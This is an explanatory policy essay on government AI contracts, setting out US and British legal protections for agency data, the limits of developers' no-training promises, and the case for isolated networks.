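These rules already prohibit the most obvious breach of a no-training promise. A developer that copied Secret prompts into the training data for its public chatbot would be moving classified information to an unapproved system, where uncleared staff could see it. The promise therefore adds little to the law for classified data. It adds much more for controlled unclassified information and usage records, which the rules on classified information don't cover.

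Part 117 was written for documents and equipment, and its rules don't suit model weights well. Contractors may normally keep classified material for two years after a contract ends unless the agency objects. That is reasonable for a technical report the company may still need, but a model fine-tuned on an archive could contain parts of thousands of reports. The agency should therefore state in the contract's security specification that the weights, adapters, caches and logs are classified, and specify when the company must return or destroy them.

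Criminal law deals mainly with people who mean to disclose secrets or are extremely careless. Under section 793(f) of Title 18, part of the Espionage Act, someone entrusted with national defence information can go to prison for up to ten years for losing it through gross negligence, or for failing to promptly report a loss they know about. Section 1924 punishes contractors and officials who knowingly remove classified documents and intend to keep them somewhere unauthorised. An engineer who steals a classified adapter could clearly face charges, but one who puts a log in the wrong training set through an ordinary mistake probably would not, so the agency would need a remedy in the contract.

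### British terms

Britain has similar protections, also divided between general purchasing policy and security rules. In 2024 the Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 02/24 advised departments to use proportionate controls to stop bidders from training AI on confidential government information. Its example was a company that trains a model on tender documents to write future bids. The note is guidance, so it protects data in a particular contract only if the department makes it a binding term.

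For material marked Secret or above, the Ministry of Defence uses a standard contract condition called DEFCON 659A. It requires the contractor to protect any matter that the ministry designates as secret, and to obtain approval before disclosing it to a subcontractor. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also applies to government contractors. Before training begins, the ministry could decide whether to designate a model's weights as secret, without waiting for a general rule on AI.

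### Whether a no-training promise is enough

Companies often present a promise not to train on customers' data as the main answer to worries about leaks. It would be enough to keep an agency's data out of commercial models if three things were true:

1. The agency can detect a breach.
2. Someone can undo it.
3. The promise binds everyone who handles the data.

Detection is the weakest of these. GSA's March draft let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users". But if a company broke its promise, the data would probably end up in its next commercial model, which the government might not be using. The agency could buy access to that model like any other customer, but asking it about a real secret would disclose the secret to the company. The agency would have to test with canaries planted beforehand, because membership inference works poorly on very large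 training sets.

A contract could require the developer to record the source of all its training data and let a cleared inspector compare those records with the government's logs. The inspector would not need the model's weights, so the company could keep them private. This inspection would catch an honest mistake, such as a script that copied the wrong folder, but not a company that falsified its records.

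A breach is also hard to undo, because reliably removing text from weights means training again from an earlier copy. Companies therefore have a reason not to look for breaches, since one they find must be reported and may require very expensive retraining, while one that nobody finds costs them nothing. GSA's liability terms do little to change this incentive. The March draft charged contractors for decommissioning a system only if it failed a separate requirement on political neutrality, and it set no specific payment for misusing data. The final terms would cap decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. An agency could still seek other damages for breach of contract, but it would have to prove the breach first.

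A single question may pass through a reseller, a developer, a cloud host, a monitoring firm and a support contractor. If each has a 2% chance of mishandling the data in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The final GSA clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data and limits cloud hosts and support firms to the access the contract requires. This is an improvement, although the main contractor demonstrates compliance partly by collecting statements from those same firms.

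Even if everyone keeps a no-training promise, a model can still give one official's documents to another or hint at a secret in its context. An agency should therefore prioritize isolation over a no-training promise. On a network with no connection to the company, the developer can't collect the agency's questions by accident, and the agency can confirm this by inspecting the network's connections. The agency then has far fewer routes out to watch, mainly visiting engineers, the equipment they remove and any files that officials approve for release.
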